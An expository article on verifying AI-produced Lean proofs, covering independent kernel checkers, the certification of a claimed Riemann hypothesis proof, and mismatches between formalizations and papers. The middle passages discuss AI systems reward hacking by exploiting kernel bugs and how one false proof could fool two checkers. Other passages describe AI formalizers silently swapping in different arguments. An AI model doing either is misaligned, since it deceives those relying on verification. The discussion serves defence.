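The claim about independent checkers did not hold for long. Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the additional mistakes from OpenAI's search, and in August it rejected both false proofs built on the equality fault. An up-to-date copy of nanoda rejects even the Collatz proof. These cases show that nanoda can reject proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. They all came from deliberate searches for bugs, so they don't show that it has ever saved mathematicians from a false theorem they believed. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), disagreements between checkers reveal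 bugs that neither would have caught alone.

De Moura defends stored proofs mainly as a protection against hostile code. Some people had proposed restricting the Lean feature that lets a program send a declaration straight to the kernel, because the false Collatz proof depended on it. De Moura called this misguided because an attacker could also write compiled files by hand or alter the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad declarations by itself, and stored proofs let it do so in a separate process. In an LCF system, the tactics normally run in the same process as the kernel, so the kernel's safety depends on the programming language keeping them apart. A runtime fault like the counter overflow could break that protection.

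Paulson has the better case about kernel size. Inductive types were involved in the Collatz bug and in the two August exploits based on equality. Breitner defends the theory behind Lean's inductive types but concedes that the code involves "hairy bookkeeping". Lean's developers are now working on a simpler logic and simpler kernels. Breitner has also written a tool that constructs any inductive type in Lean from five basic ones and proves that the type's rules hold, which is close to the approach Paulson recommends. The tool caught both August exploits.

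A small LCF kernel may well be the safest choice for a proof by a careful human author. When the proof is millions of lines from an AI system that the reader has no reason to trust, it is worth the extra gigabytes to have an exported file that can be checked without running any of the author's code.

### How much a second checker helps

A second checker helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose an AI system has produced an invalid proof by accident, and each of two checkers has a 1% chance of accepting it. If their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is 1% of 1%, or 1 in 10,000. A third such checker would reduce the chance to 1 in 1,000,000.

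Suppose the second checker reuses some of the first one's code, so that half of the first checker's errors also occur in the second. When the first accepts the invalid proof, the second will accept it too in about half of the cases. Adding the second checker then cuts the risk that both are wrong from 1% to about 0.5%, whereas an independent one would have cut it by a factor of 100. Lean4lean would not have helped with the bug behind the Collatz proof.

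Checkers can share mistakes without sharing code, because their programmers may misunderstand the same rule or overlook the same special case. Breitner's Kernel Arena tests 36 checkers on 97 invalid proofs. Twenty-seven checkers accept none of the proofs, but six accept the same one, which concerns the rules generated for an inductive type. No checker in the Arena accepts more than 6 of the 97. If all six checkers had that error rate and their errors were independent, they would all accept a particular invalid proof only about once in 18 million cases. However, two pairs among the six have names that suggest a common origin, such as metalean-slow and metalean-fast. Many of the tests also target weak points where people had already found bugs, so the errors in them are harder to catch than a typical accidental error.

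The calculation changes again if someone is trying to fool both checkers. Suppose each attempt has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past two independent checkers. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 10,000 attempts and over 99% after 50,000. An AI system can easily make that many attempts. It can also look for a bug in each checker separately and then write one proof that exploits both, which works better than guessing.

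An attacker can't always combine two bugs, because both checkers must accept every step of the proof. The Collatz bug was unusually well suited to this because Lean's kernel ignored one expression completely, so that expression could be whatever the other checker would wrongly accept. The notes for Lean 4.32.2 warn that the same trick would work with other bugs in an independent checker, and advise people who may face malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Updating both checkers removes the known bugs, so an attacker has to find a new one in each.

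Readers who trust the author can use the figures for accidents. It is less clear whether those figures suit AI-written proofs. Xena mentions the common worry that AI systems "will reward hack", meaning that they will find illegitimate ways to get the result their training rewards. If that result is acceptance by Lean, a system could get it by exploiting a kernel bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner wrote on December 3, 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being explicitly asked to. He had seen only "publicity stunts" made to look as if the agent had been sneaky. This is reassuring about the systems in use so far. But AI agents at OpenAI produced working exploits when asked, so readers should use checkers that would withstand an attack.

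### Checkers that come with a proof

Using more checkers and hunting for more bugs lowers the risk but can't rule out bugs in any one checker. A verified checker comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Carneiro had been working toward one for Lean for years with lean4lean, and HOL Light already had a verified version called Candle. In the summer of 2026, Breitner looked for a faster way to build a verified checker for Lean.

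On July 30 Breitner asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for a checker that would justify each of its steps with a small proof in set theory. Such a checker needs no general proof of its own correctness, because each run produces its own evidence. It checked a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow for practical use, so Breitner abandoned it after a few weeks. Claude then wrote the next checker, con-leche, in Lean, along with a proof of its correctness. De Moura notes that Breitner supervised the work heavily.

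The theorem about con-leche is that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. A model assigns a set to each type and an element of that set to each object of the type. A proof of a statement corresponds to an element of the statement's set, which has one element if the statement is true and none if it is false. A proof of `False` would therefore correspond to an element of the empty set, so con-leche cannot accept one. The theorem's proof covers every kind of step the actual program can take, so it rules out coding mistakes like those found in Lean's kernel over the summer. It also answers doubts about Lean's logic, provided the set theory is consistent.

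Con-leche's safety has not made it slow. In the Arena, it checks Mathlib in about half the official kernel's computing time. It accepts none of the 97 invalid proofs, but it gives no verdict on three of them and six of the 150 valid ones, because it does not support every feature of Lean. A reader whose project uses an unsupported feature has to rely on other checkers.

The theorem applies to con-leche's code as written in Lean, but a mistake in compiling that code into a runnable program could still make it accept a false proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. The two checkers are far from independent because they share this algorithm, but the proof covers it. The remaining risk lies in their compilers and runtimes,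 which are different. To pass both checkers, a false proof would have to exploit faults in both systems, and de Moura considers it very unlikely that Lean and Rust have the same one.

Someone also has to read the theorem about con-leche because, like any formal statement, it might be weaker than it seems if it defined a term such as "accepts" or "model" wrongly. Probably only specialists can judge this, but they have to do it only once for the checker, not for every proof it checks.

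De Moura expected lean4lean to be fully verified within a few months of October 2026. According to Breitner, there were rumors by December that AI had finished the missing theory, but nobody had published it. Unlike verifying con-leche, trying to prove lean4lean correct is likely to expose mistakes in the official kernel, because lean4lean follows that kernel's code closely. De Moura thinks finishing the proof would have exposed the Collatz bug.

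### Can Lean check its own checker?

Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is correct. A bug in that kernel wouldn't necessarily invalidate the proof, although relying on the kernel looks circular when people want a verified checker partly to guard against such bugs. For the proof to be wrong, it would have to contain an error that the kernel missed because of a bug. The summer's exploits took deliberate effort, and most needed constructions that do not come up in ordinary Lean code.

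Other checkers can check the proof too. The Arena includes an export of the con-leche project, and nanoda and lean4lean both accept it. Con-leche also accepts it, but that is very little extra evidence, because a checker that accepted everything would also accept a proof of its own correctness.

*A self-verifying theorem prover* describes an older project, a series of eleven checkers for another logic. The Level 1 checker allows only the most primitive steps and is simple enough for people to judge by reading it. Each later level allows new kinds of steps, which make proofs shorter, and a chain of proofs leads back from the powerful Level 11 checker to the first. Trust in the whole series therefore depends on a short program that people have read, but a compiler still has to process that program. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive describes this as a bootstrapping problem, in which people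 verify their tools with other tools that are unverified or that an unverified compiler produced.

Better engineering could shorten the list of things to trust, but it cannot remove the assumption that the logic is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931, in his second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency if it can handle basic arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own consistency, so even if someone found such a proof, it would not show that the system is consistent.

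The proof about con-leche shows that if a certain set theory is consistent, then con-leche never accepts a proof of `False`. This is compatible with Gödel's theorem because the proof assumes the set theory is consistent. Without some such assumption, a proof in Lean would amount to Lean proving the consistency of its own logic, which the theorem rules out. Somebody could prove the set theory consistent in a stronger theory, but that proof would rely on the consistency of the stronger theory, which the stronger theory could not prove either.

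Therefore, neither a checker nor a proof on paper can make a reader certain that mathematics is free of contradictions. A contradiction in ZFC would force mathematicians to re-examine proofs in journals as well as proofs in Lean. The inaccessible cardinals are an additional assumption that most published proofs do not make. A contradiction that involved only them would undermine the guarantee for con-leche, but it would not necessarily affect a theorem whose Lean proof could also be carried out in ZFC.

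## A worked case: the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He released a four-page note and a Lean project in 14 parts, but no paper. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge and Claude had drafted a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. Alpöge said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

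Anyone checking the proof therefore had only the Lean code to work from. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the project, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. According to Maier, they contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. The file `Main.lean` states five theorems and proves each by citing results from the other files. One of them is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`, where the word after the colon names Mathlib's one-line definition of the hypothesis. The other four restate the hypothesis and extend it to Dirichlet L-functions.

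The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at 13:55 UTC the next day, about 21 hours after Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, finished compiling the code. The public record has separate evidence on each of Kevin Buzzard's four questions.

### A statement older than the proof

The formal statement must match the informal one. Loeffler and Stoll published their account of Mathlib's statement in July 2025, 16 months before the release, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded Mathlib's statement to suit a proof. Number theorists also had time to find faults in it, such as the missing clause about s = 1. Sutherland compared the compiled files and ruled out the possibility that the project had used an altered copy of Mathlib.

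Readers who distrust Mathlib's zeta function can look at a consequence whose statement does not use it. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing Lean formalization to prove Robin's inequality, which is that for every whole number n above 5040, the divisors of n add up to less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is Euler's constant. The number 5040 itself narrowly fails, because its divisors add up to 19,344 and the bound is about 19,237.

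Guy Robin proved in 1984 that this inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If an error had made Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis trivially true, deriving Robin's inequality from it would have been as hard as proving the real hypothesis. The combined result passed a full run of Comparator.

### Compiling the code

Sutherland's build finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. According to Torres's digest of the coverage, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University was the next person to compile the code. By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities knew of dozens of successful builds that had all produced the same export. Matching exports are better evidence than the number of reported successes, because a fault on one machine would probably have changed its export.

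On the first day, the record did not include a build isolated from the network and the rest of the machine. Volunteers completed one by the morning of November 22, and Maier reports that it produced exactly the same export as the original build.

The map's import graph shows that every file except `Main.lean`, which is the end of the chain, is imported by at least one other file. This contradicts a claim on the website Hacker News that nothing referred to 204 of the files. Unreferenced files would be worrying if the main theorem were in one that Lean never compiled.

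### Which theorem the code proves

The third question is whether the code proves the right statement, without gaps or extra assumptions. All five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland also looked for axioms that the theorems do not use and found 15 in total, all in Lean's core files. Volunteers searched the source code and found no `sorry`.

Maier mentions that some of the tactics skip the checks Lean usually makes before a proof reaches the kernel. This is legitimate because only the kernel's check determines whether a proof is accepted, but it leaves the kernel as the only safeguard for those parts of the proof. This was one reason for using several kernels.

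To find out what the main theorem says, members of the community wrote a challenge file containing the five statements. Sutherland exported the challenge separately, and the hash of that export matched the hash of the community's. The exported challenge is about 0.35 gigabytes, and the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes.

Two programs then compared them. The comparison mode of Con-leche, Joachim Breitner's verified checker, confirmed all five theorems at 21:19 UTC. Comparator had confirmed the statements and the axioms by 22:05, but it still had to run the whole proof through its kernels. Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run.

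### Verdicts, refusals and timeouts

The remaining question is whether the proof exploits a bug in a checker. The table lists what happened when people ran the original 17-million-line proof through different checkers. Times are in UTC on November 20 unless the table gives another date.

| Checker | Input | Verdict | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 |
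| nanoda | Full export | Accepted | Finished 19:05, after 28 minutes on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newest version | Full export | Accepted | Finished 21:19, after just over 3 minutes on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | Compiled files | Accepted all 175,187, five of them on a second attempt | Finished about 21:55 |
| con-ron | Full export | Accepted | By the morning of November 22 |
| Lean's default and "paranoid" kernels | Full export | None yet in Sutherland's runs | Still running at 22:05 |

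The versions of the checkers con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof, meaning they stopped without a verdict, because they did not support a reflexive inductive type that it uses. An object of such a type can contain a function that returns further objects of the same type, as in a tree with a separate branch for every natural number. The newest version of con-leche supported the type and accepted the proof.

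A rejection would have meant that a step in the proof failed the checker's tests. Declining a proof is only weak evidence about whether it is valid. For example, *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"*, a results page in Breitner's Kernel Arena, shows a checker that declines 33 of the 150 valid test proofs and 11 of the 97 invalid ones.

The copy of lean4lean that came with Lean 4.36.0 could not read the proof because Alpöge's project used an earlier version of Lean. Sutherland built a copy for that version, and it accepted all but five of the files. Those five contained long calculations that the checker has to carry out itself, and it reached its step limit, a cap on how much work it does before stopping. When Sutherland raised the limit, all five passed. A higher limit lets the checker do more work but does not change its rules, so it cannot make an invalid proof valid.

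The two Lean kernels were slow on the export because they use only one thread. Nanoda took 28 minutes on 80 threads, which is at most 37 hours of work for a single thread. If Lean's kernel took that long, a run started on the evening of the release would have ended on the morning of November 22.

Accounts of this last check differ slightly. The joint statement of November 21 lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export, but Maier wrote that the export runs of both Lean kernels still had no verdict the next morning. Someone else's run may have finished sooner, or the statement may have been referring to the check of the compiled files. Lean's kernel had already accepted all of those files, so the export run would mainly guard against a project tampering with its own compiled files. Nanoda, con-leche and con-ron had all read the export, so such tampering is very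 unlikely to have mattered.

### The four theorems that came with their own statements

Mathlib supplied the statement of `riemannHypothesis`. The statements of the other four theorems came from the release itself, so no one had vetted them beforehand. Comparator could confirm that the code proves them as written, but the challenge file has the same wording as the release, so a match does not show that the wording is right. Someone had to check that by reading the statements.

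There was little to read. Artificial Wasteland prints all four definitions, which take up fewer than 20 lines:

- `RiemannZetaZerosOnLine` is the Riemann hypothesis again. Lean recognizes it as equivalent to Mathlib's version simply by unfolding the definitions.
- `DirichletLNonvanishingRightOfHalf` says that a Dirichlet L-function is never zero where the real part of s is greater than ½. It leaves out s = 1 for the functions that, like ζ, have no value there in ordinary mathematics.
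- `DirichletLZerosOnLine` says that any zero whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1 has real part ½.
- `PrimitiveDirichletLZerosOnLine` says the same about primitive characters, which are the repeating patterns of coefficients that do not come from a shorter pattern. It follows from `DirichletLZerosOnLine`.

All of them use Mathlib's definitions of ζ and the L-functions. Loeffler and Stoll had used the L-function definition to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definition were wrong.

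Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published an explanation of why the five statements express the intended hypotheses. Artificial Wasteland tested the boundaries in Lean and found that even the statement about primitive characters would be false if it included zeros with real part 0. For example, the L-function with repeating coefficients 1, −1, −1, 1, 0 is zero at s = 0.

As of November 26, the joint certification covered only the Riemann hypothesis, according to Naru News's *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The same checkers accepted all five proofs, so the proof of the generalized hypothesis is as well tested as the proof of the original one, but fewer experts had vetted the statement of the generalized hypothesis. The name can also mislead, because many mathematicians use "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions. The release covers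 Dirichlet L-functions but not, for instance, the Dedekind zeta functions, which generalize ζ to larger number systems.

### A version 200 times shorter

On November 25, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released *grh-lean*, a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length, and a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines.

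Rubinstein, who had already checked the original, finished checking the compact edition on November 26. All 794 files compiled, and the theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Comparator confirmed the five statements, and six kernels accepted the proof: Lean's default and paranoid kernels, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. The run took five hours. Rubinstein ran Comparator without its sandbox because Waterloo's computers did not allow it, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result. There is no doubt that Lean's own kernels finished checking the compact edition's export.

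The file that states the four extra theorems is byte-for-byte identical in both releases. But the two projects use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland found that some of the lower-level definitions had changed between them, so the same line could in principle mean different things in each project. Artificial Wasteland quotes his caution that "we have not checked formally that the two versions are equivalent".

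This is unlikely to matter for ζ, because any version of Mathlib that proves the two properties that determine ζ has the right function, whatever construction it uses. Artificial Wasteland also compiled its 32 theorems about the statements against both versions of Mathlib, and all passed. These tests would have exposed many possible differences between the versions, but they do not prove that the versions are equivalent.

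### Masullo's 940-page draft

At 18:18 UTC on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, published a different proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Vakil wrote that the number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying the draft for months and given extensive feedback, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text, and to show it to more experts before announcing it. Alpöge's release changed that, and Vakil asked readers to check the draft quickly and formalize it.

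About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in the proof, found with the help of AI models. In the update as Torres quotes it, Vakil did not say how serious the problems were. In the latest report, from November 23, the blog post Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says Conrad described the manuscript as "undergoing major revision". Experts could not judge whether the method works until that revision was complete, so the draft has been neither established as a proof nor shown to fail.

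During the same eight hours, nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean all accepted Alpöge's proof. With a large enough computer, outsiders who knew no number theory could establish that his theorem was proved. To judge Masullo's draft on the first day, they had to rely on Vakil's trust in Conrad or know enough to assess the reported problems themselves. AI models sped up the search for possible errors, but someone still had to decide whether each one was real and whether Masullo could repair it.

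An incomplete written draft does have the advantage that an expert can learn an idea from one chapter even if another contains a mistake. Conrad could suggest changes because he could follow the argument. Alpöge's unpublished prose version would have had this advantage only in theory. Even if a specialist needed just one month to read Masullo's 940 pages, 250,000 pages at the same speed would take 22 years.

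The Lean proof establishes that Masullo's conclusion about Dirichlet L-functions is true. It doesn't show that the argument in Masullo's draft is valid, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. To check that argument, experts will have to finish reading it or somebody will have to formalize it.

### Who certified the proof, and what anyone can confirm

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued the certificate as a joint statement, and the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed it. They certified the proof as valid without reading it through. Those who approved it include experts on Lean and on Mathlib's definitions, and much of the public evidence came from checks by Sutherland and Rubinstein at their universities.

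This matters because Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. According to Maier, the company's shares had started trading the day before the release. Sutherland and Rubinstein both used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to run the checks, but the verdicts came from the checkers, and both mathematicians published their records. Anyone who worries that Claude misreported something can type the commands by hand.

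This takes a large computer but no knowledge of Lean. Sutherland provides the exported proof as a 7.7-gigabyte download, together with the challenge, their hashes and the commands, so a reader doesn't need to compile anything in Alpöge's project. The full Comparator run requires about 100 gigabytes of memory and 70 gigabytes of disk space. Con-leche alone needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took less than four minutes on Sutherland's 64 threads, so a reader could rent a suitable machine for an hour.

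Readers can even write the challenge for the main theorem themselves, because it is only two lines long:

```
import Mathlib
theorem riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := sorry
```

They should use the same version of Mathlib as Alpöge did, or Comparator may reject the match over a harmless change in a definition. They should also check that the configuration file permits only the three standard axioms. If the run succeeds, they have confirmed for themselves that Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` has a proof. A reader who knows neither Lean nor complex analysis still has to rely on Loeffler, Stoll and the other mathematicians who have examined this definition to know that it expresses Riemann's hypothesis of 1859.

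## When the formal proof and the written paper differ

When a release includes both a paper and a Lean proof, Lean checks only the formal proof, which may prove the theorem in a different way. The paper can therefore contain false lemmas and invalid steps even though its main theorem is true.

Such errors matter because mathematicians cite a paper's lemmas and adapt its methods to other problems, as well as using its final theorems. Bastounis and colleagues add that AI systems learn from published mathematics, so an error in a paper could also harm later systems.

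### A wrong argument turns into a correct proof

When an AI system formalizes a written proof, someone usually chooses the formal statement and gives it to the system along with the text. The system writes Lean code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. This procedure doesn't test whether the code still follows the text. If the written argument is wrong, Lean will reject any faithful translation of it, so the system can finish only by finding a different argument.

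Bastounis and colleagues demonstrate this with school algebra. Their theorem is that x³ − x² − x + 1 is at least 0 for every real number x ≥ −1. They wrote a deliberately faulty proof, in which the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and both factors are nonnegative when x ≥ −1. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the polynomial is 1 but the product is −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. They then asked ChatGPT to write this argument as a Lean proof. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Such a proof can look like this:

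```
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

The line starting with `have` states the factorization, and `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, proves it. Lean would reject the file if that line contained the faulty factorization. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could easily conclude that the faulty proof was correct.

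ChatGPT also replaced an argument that was correct. The theorem was that if A is a symmetric matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof changes coordinates to make A diagonal, so the sum becomes the sum of the squares of A's eigenvalues. The Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and gets the sum of the squares of all the entries of A. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), both sums are 18. Both proofs are valid, but Lean never checked the written proof's change of coordinates.

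Formalization can test a paper's argument if the people doing it follow that argument and report where it fails. Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, recommends it to mathematicians who are unsure of their own proofs. Lee's example is the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Peter Scholze proposed it in December 2020 to find out whether a proof was correct, and a team led by Johan Commelin completed it in July 2022. An AI system also gets an error message when a step fails, but it may repair the step without telling anyone. According to Scientific American, Math Inc.'s systems can detect and correct minor errors in papers. Readers of those papers would benefit more if every such system listed its corrections, as Axiom did for its proof of the classification of finite simple groups.

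### Two mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids with internal friction (viscosity) move. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the speed of an idealized fluid can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. The paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, is about 165 pages long. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that formalizing and verifying the proof in Lean took another 17 hours, using GPT-6 Astra.

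Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether particular passages in the paper matched the Lean code. ChatGPT took just over three minutes to answer each question. They then confirmed two mismatches by hand, work they describe as delicate and very time-consuming.

One mismatch is in an estimate in Lemma 8.6. The lemma takes a smooth function F that repeats in two directions and finds a function φ whose rate of change in a certain direction is F. The estimate bounds the size of φ and its first m derivatives, given bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 in the paper and m + 5 in the Lean version.

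The numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k = (k₁, k₂). Let |k| be the distance of k from the origin.

- Finding φ can multiply the coefficient of wave k by up to a constant times |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to a constant times |k|ᵐ.
- If the derivatives of F are bounded up to order m + 4, the coefficients of F are at most a constant times 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
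- The product is at most a constant times 1/|k|³. About r pairs lie at a distance of roughly r, so the total behaves like the sum of r · 1/r³ = 1/r² over all r, which is finite.

The Lean proof uses a cruder bound that leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead of 1/|k|³, so it requires one more derivative and gives a weaker estimate. For a wave that grows 1,000-fold with each derivative, the Lean bound is about 1,000 times larger than the paper's, apart from constants.

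The theorem still holds, because the Lean proof establishes it using the weaker estimate. The paper's sharper estimate may also be true, and the calculation above supports it. But Lean has not checked the paper's argument for that estimate, so anyone who wants to use it elsewhere has to check the argument first.

The other mismatch is in the proof that no second solution exists. OpenAI constructed one flow that blows up. To conclude that no smooth flow exists, it also had to rule out a second flow that has the same start and force but stays smooth forever. Lemma 10.5 does this by showing that the difference between two solutions' velocities is zero. One step bounds an integral that involves the difference between their pressures.

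The paper's bound depends only on the size of the velocity difference. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and the paper's bound does not follow from it. The paper's proof cites a published theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses only an easier case of that theorem and compensates with a step that introduces the extra dependence. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time before the blowup, while the paper's bound holds only at almost every time.

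Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, and they concede that the Lean code "tells us that the theorem is correct". They write in their abstract that the process may offer "no confidence" in the original argument, which seems too strong for these examples. In both, the Lean proof has the same goal as the paper and differs in the details of an estimate. A hopeless overall plan would probably have been a poor guide for writing the Lean proof, so the successful formalization is some evidence for the paper's plan, but very little for any particular line. We also can't tell from two mismatches how many others there are in 165 pages. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find substantial mismatches in OpenAI's companion paper on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, but they have not examined it in detail.

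### An argument that no program can translate every text

Certifying a whole paper would require a faithful translation of every definition, lemma and proof. In 2026 Meta announced such a translation of 26 textbooks, with 45,000 declarations that Lean had accepted. Hales lists the project among the milestones of autoformalization, but members of the Lean community harshly criticized it. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements. He could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful.

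Bastounis and colleagues argue that no AI system can fully solve this problem. Their argument has four steps:

1. A faithful translator has to translate a passage that has a definite meaning and refuse one that does not.
2. A passage can lack a definite meaning because it refers to a number that does not exist.
3. Whether the number exists can be harder to determine than whether a program halts.
4. So no program can always either translate a passage faithfully or correctly refuse.

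To support the third step, they imagine a textbook with a numbered list of all polynomials with integer coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x₉. For one of these polynomials, the textbook defines a as the smallest natural number n for which the polynomial has no zero in natural numbers x₁, …, x₉. It then sets r = 1/(a + 1) and states that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

Suppose the polynomial is x₁² − n. It has a zero when n is 0 or 1 but not when n is 2, so a = 2, r = 1/3, and the remark is true. Now suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. It has a zero for every n, at x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so a does not exist. Then r does not exist either, and the remark has no meaning.

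No program can tell these cases apart for every polynomial. Work on Hilbert's tenth problem, which was to find a method for deciding whether polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, showed how to turn any computer program into a polynomial that has a zero for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. For that polynomial, a exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input. Even a device that solved the halting problem could not always settle this. You could use it to test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and you would eventually find an input on which the program runs forever if there were one, but otherwise you would never finish. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no other way of using the device works in every case, and that more complicated definitions lead to still harder questions, without limit.

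A translator could instead keep trying until Lean accepted something, but Lean's default values make that unsafe. Mathlib's `sInf` gives the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. For x₁ + x₂ − n, a translation that used `sInf` would set a = 0 and r = 1, and Lean would accept the remark even though the textbook's definition of r fails.

### What the argument implies for one short statement

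Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply as of early December 2026. The mathematics looks sound, but it rules out only a program that handles every text. Somebody may still be able to settle a particular case, as with the two polynomials above. Church and Turing's theorem sets a similar limit on deciding which statements have proofs, yet an AI system still proved the Riemann hypothesis.

The argument also requires the translator to always give an answer. A translator that can decline to answer can handle the textbook example safely. It could use `Nat.find`, another Mathlib function, which picks the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. There is no such proof for x₁ + x₂ − n, so the translator would correctly stop without an answer. It would also stop in some cases where the number exists but no proof is available, which is inconvenient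 but not misleading. This precaution would not prevent ordinary slips, such as writing "prime" where the text has "odd".

The result is therefore a reason to distrust a company that promises software that can translate any mathematical text faithfully. It doesn't cast doubt on a statement as short as Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, which people have checked clause by clause.

The result also doesn't explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes paper, since "four derivatives" is unambiguous. The Lean proof differs from the paper because Lean did not check that the two matched. That practical criticism would stand even without the theoretical argument.

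Another way to get a trustworthy paper would be to translate the Lean proof into English. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would still have to check the translation and compare it with the original paper. The comparison is unnecessary if people only want a correct written proof, because they can publish the translation instead of the original. Lean code has a definite meaning, so the textbook construction does not apply when translating from Lean to English. The English could still misdescribe the code, so a mathematician would have to review it.

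### The Clay problem and the force

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description, *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022), asks for a proof of any one of four statements:

| Statement | Space | Outside force | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Unlimited | None | Every smooth start has a flow that stays smooth forever |
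| (B) | Repeating in three directions | None | The same as (A) |
| (C) | Unlimited | A smooth force allowed | For some start and force, no flow stays smooth forever |
| (D) | Repeating in three directions | A smooth force allowed | The same as (C) |

OpenAI proved statements (C) and (D) for a fluid that starts at rest, and its announcement mentions the force. Proving one statement is enough, so the result solves the problem as the institute posed it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem description, was "thrilled that the problem was solved", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

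Still, (A) and (C) could both have been true, if fluids with no outside force always stayed smooth but a well-chosen force could make one blow up. So OpenAI's September theorem left open whether blowup can happen without a force. On November 20 Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that it can, also with a Lean formalization. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls the accompanying paper "technically human-readable" but says it needs more work to become a proper, professionally written proof.

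OpenAI notes that for any flow, you can define the force as whatever makes the equations balance. You could pick a flow that blows up and then calculate the force it needs. The hard part is keeping the force smooth even at the moment of blowup. A reader of the formal statement should therefore check that it requires a smooth force, because without that requirement the statement would be easy to prove.

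OpenAI's flow is a shrinking vortex. When a short time τ remains, its core has a volume of roughly τ^(3/2 − h) and a speed of roughly τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. As τ approaches 0, the speed grows without limit. The core's energy is roughly its volume times the square of its speed, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), so it shrinks to 0. The terms in the equations become enormous, and most of the paper is about making them cancel so precisely that the remaining force is smooth.

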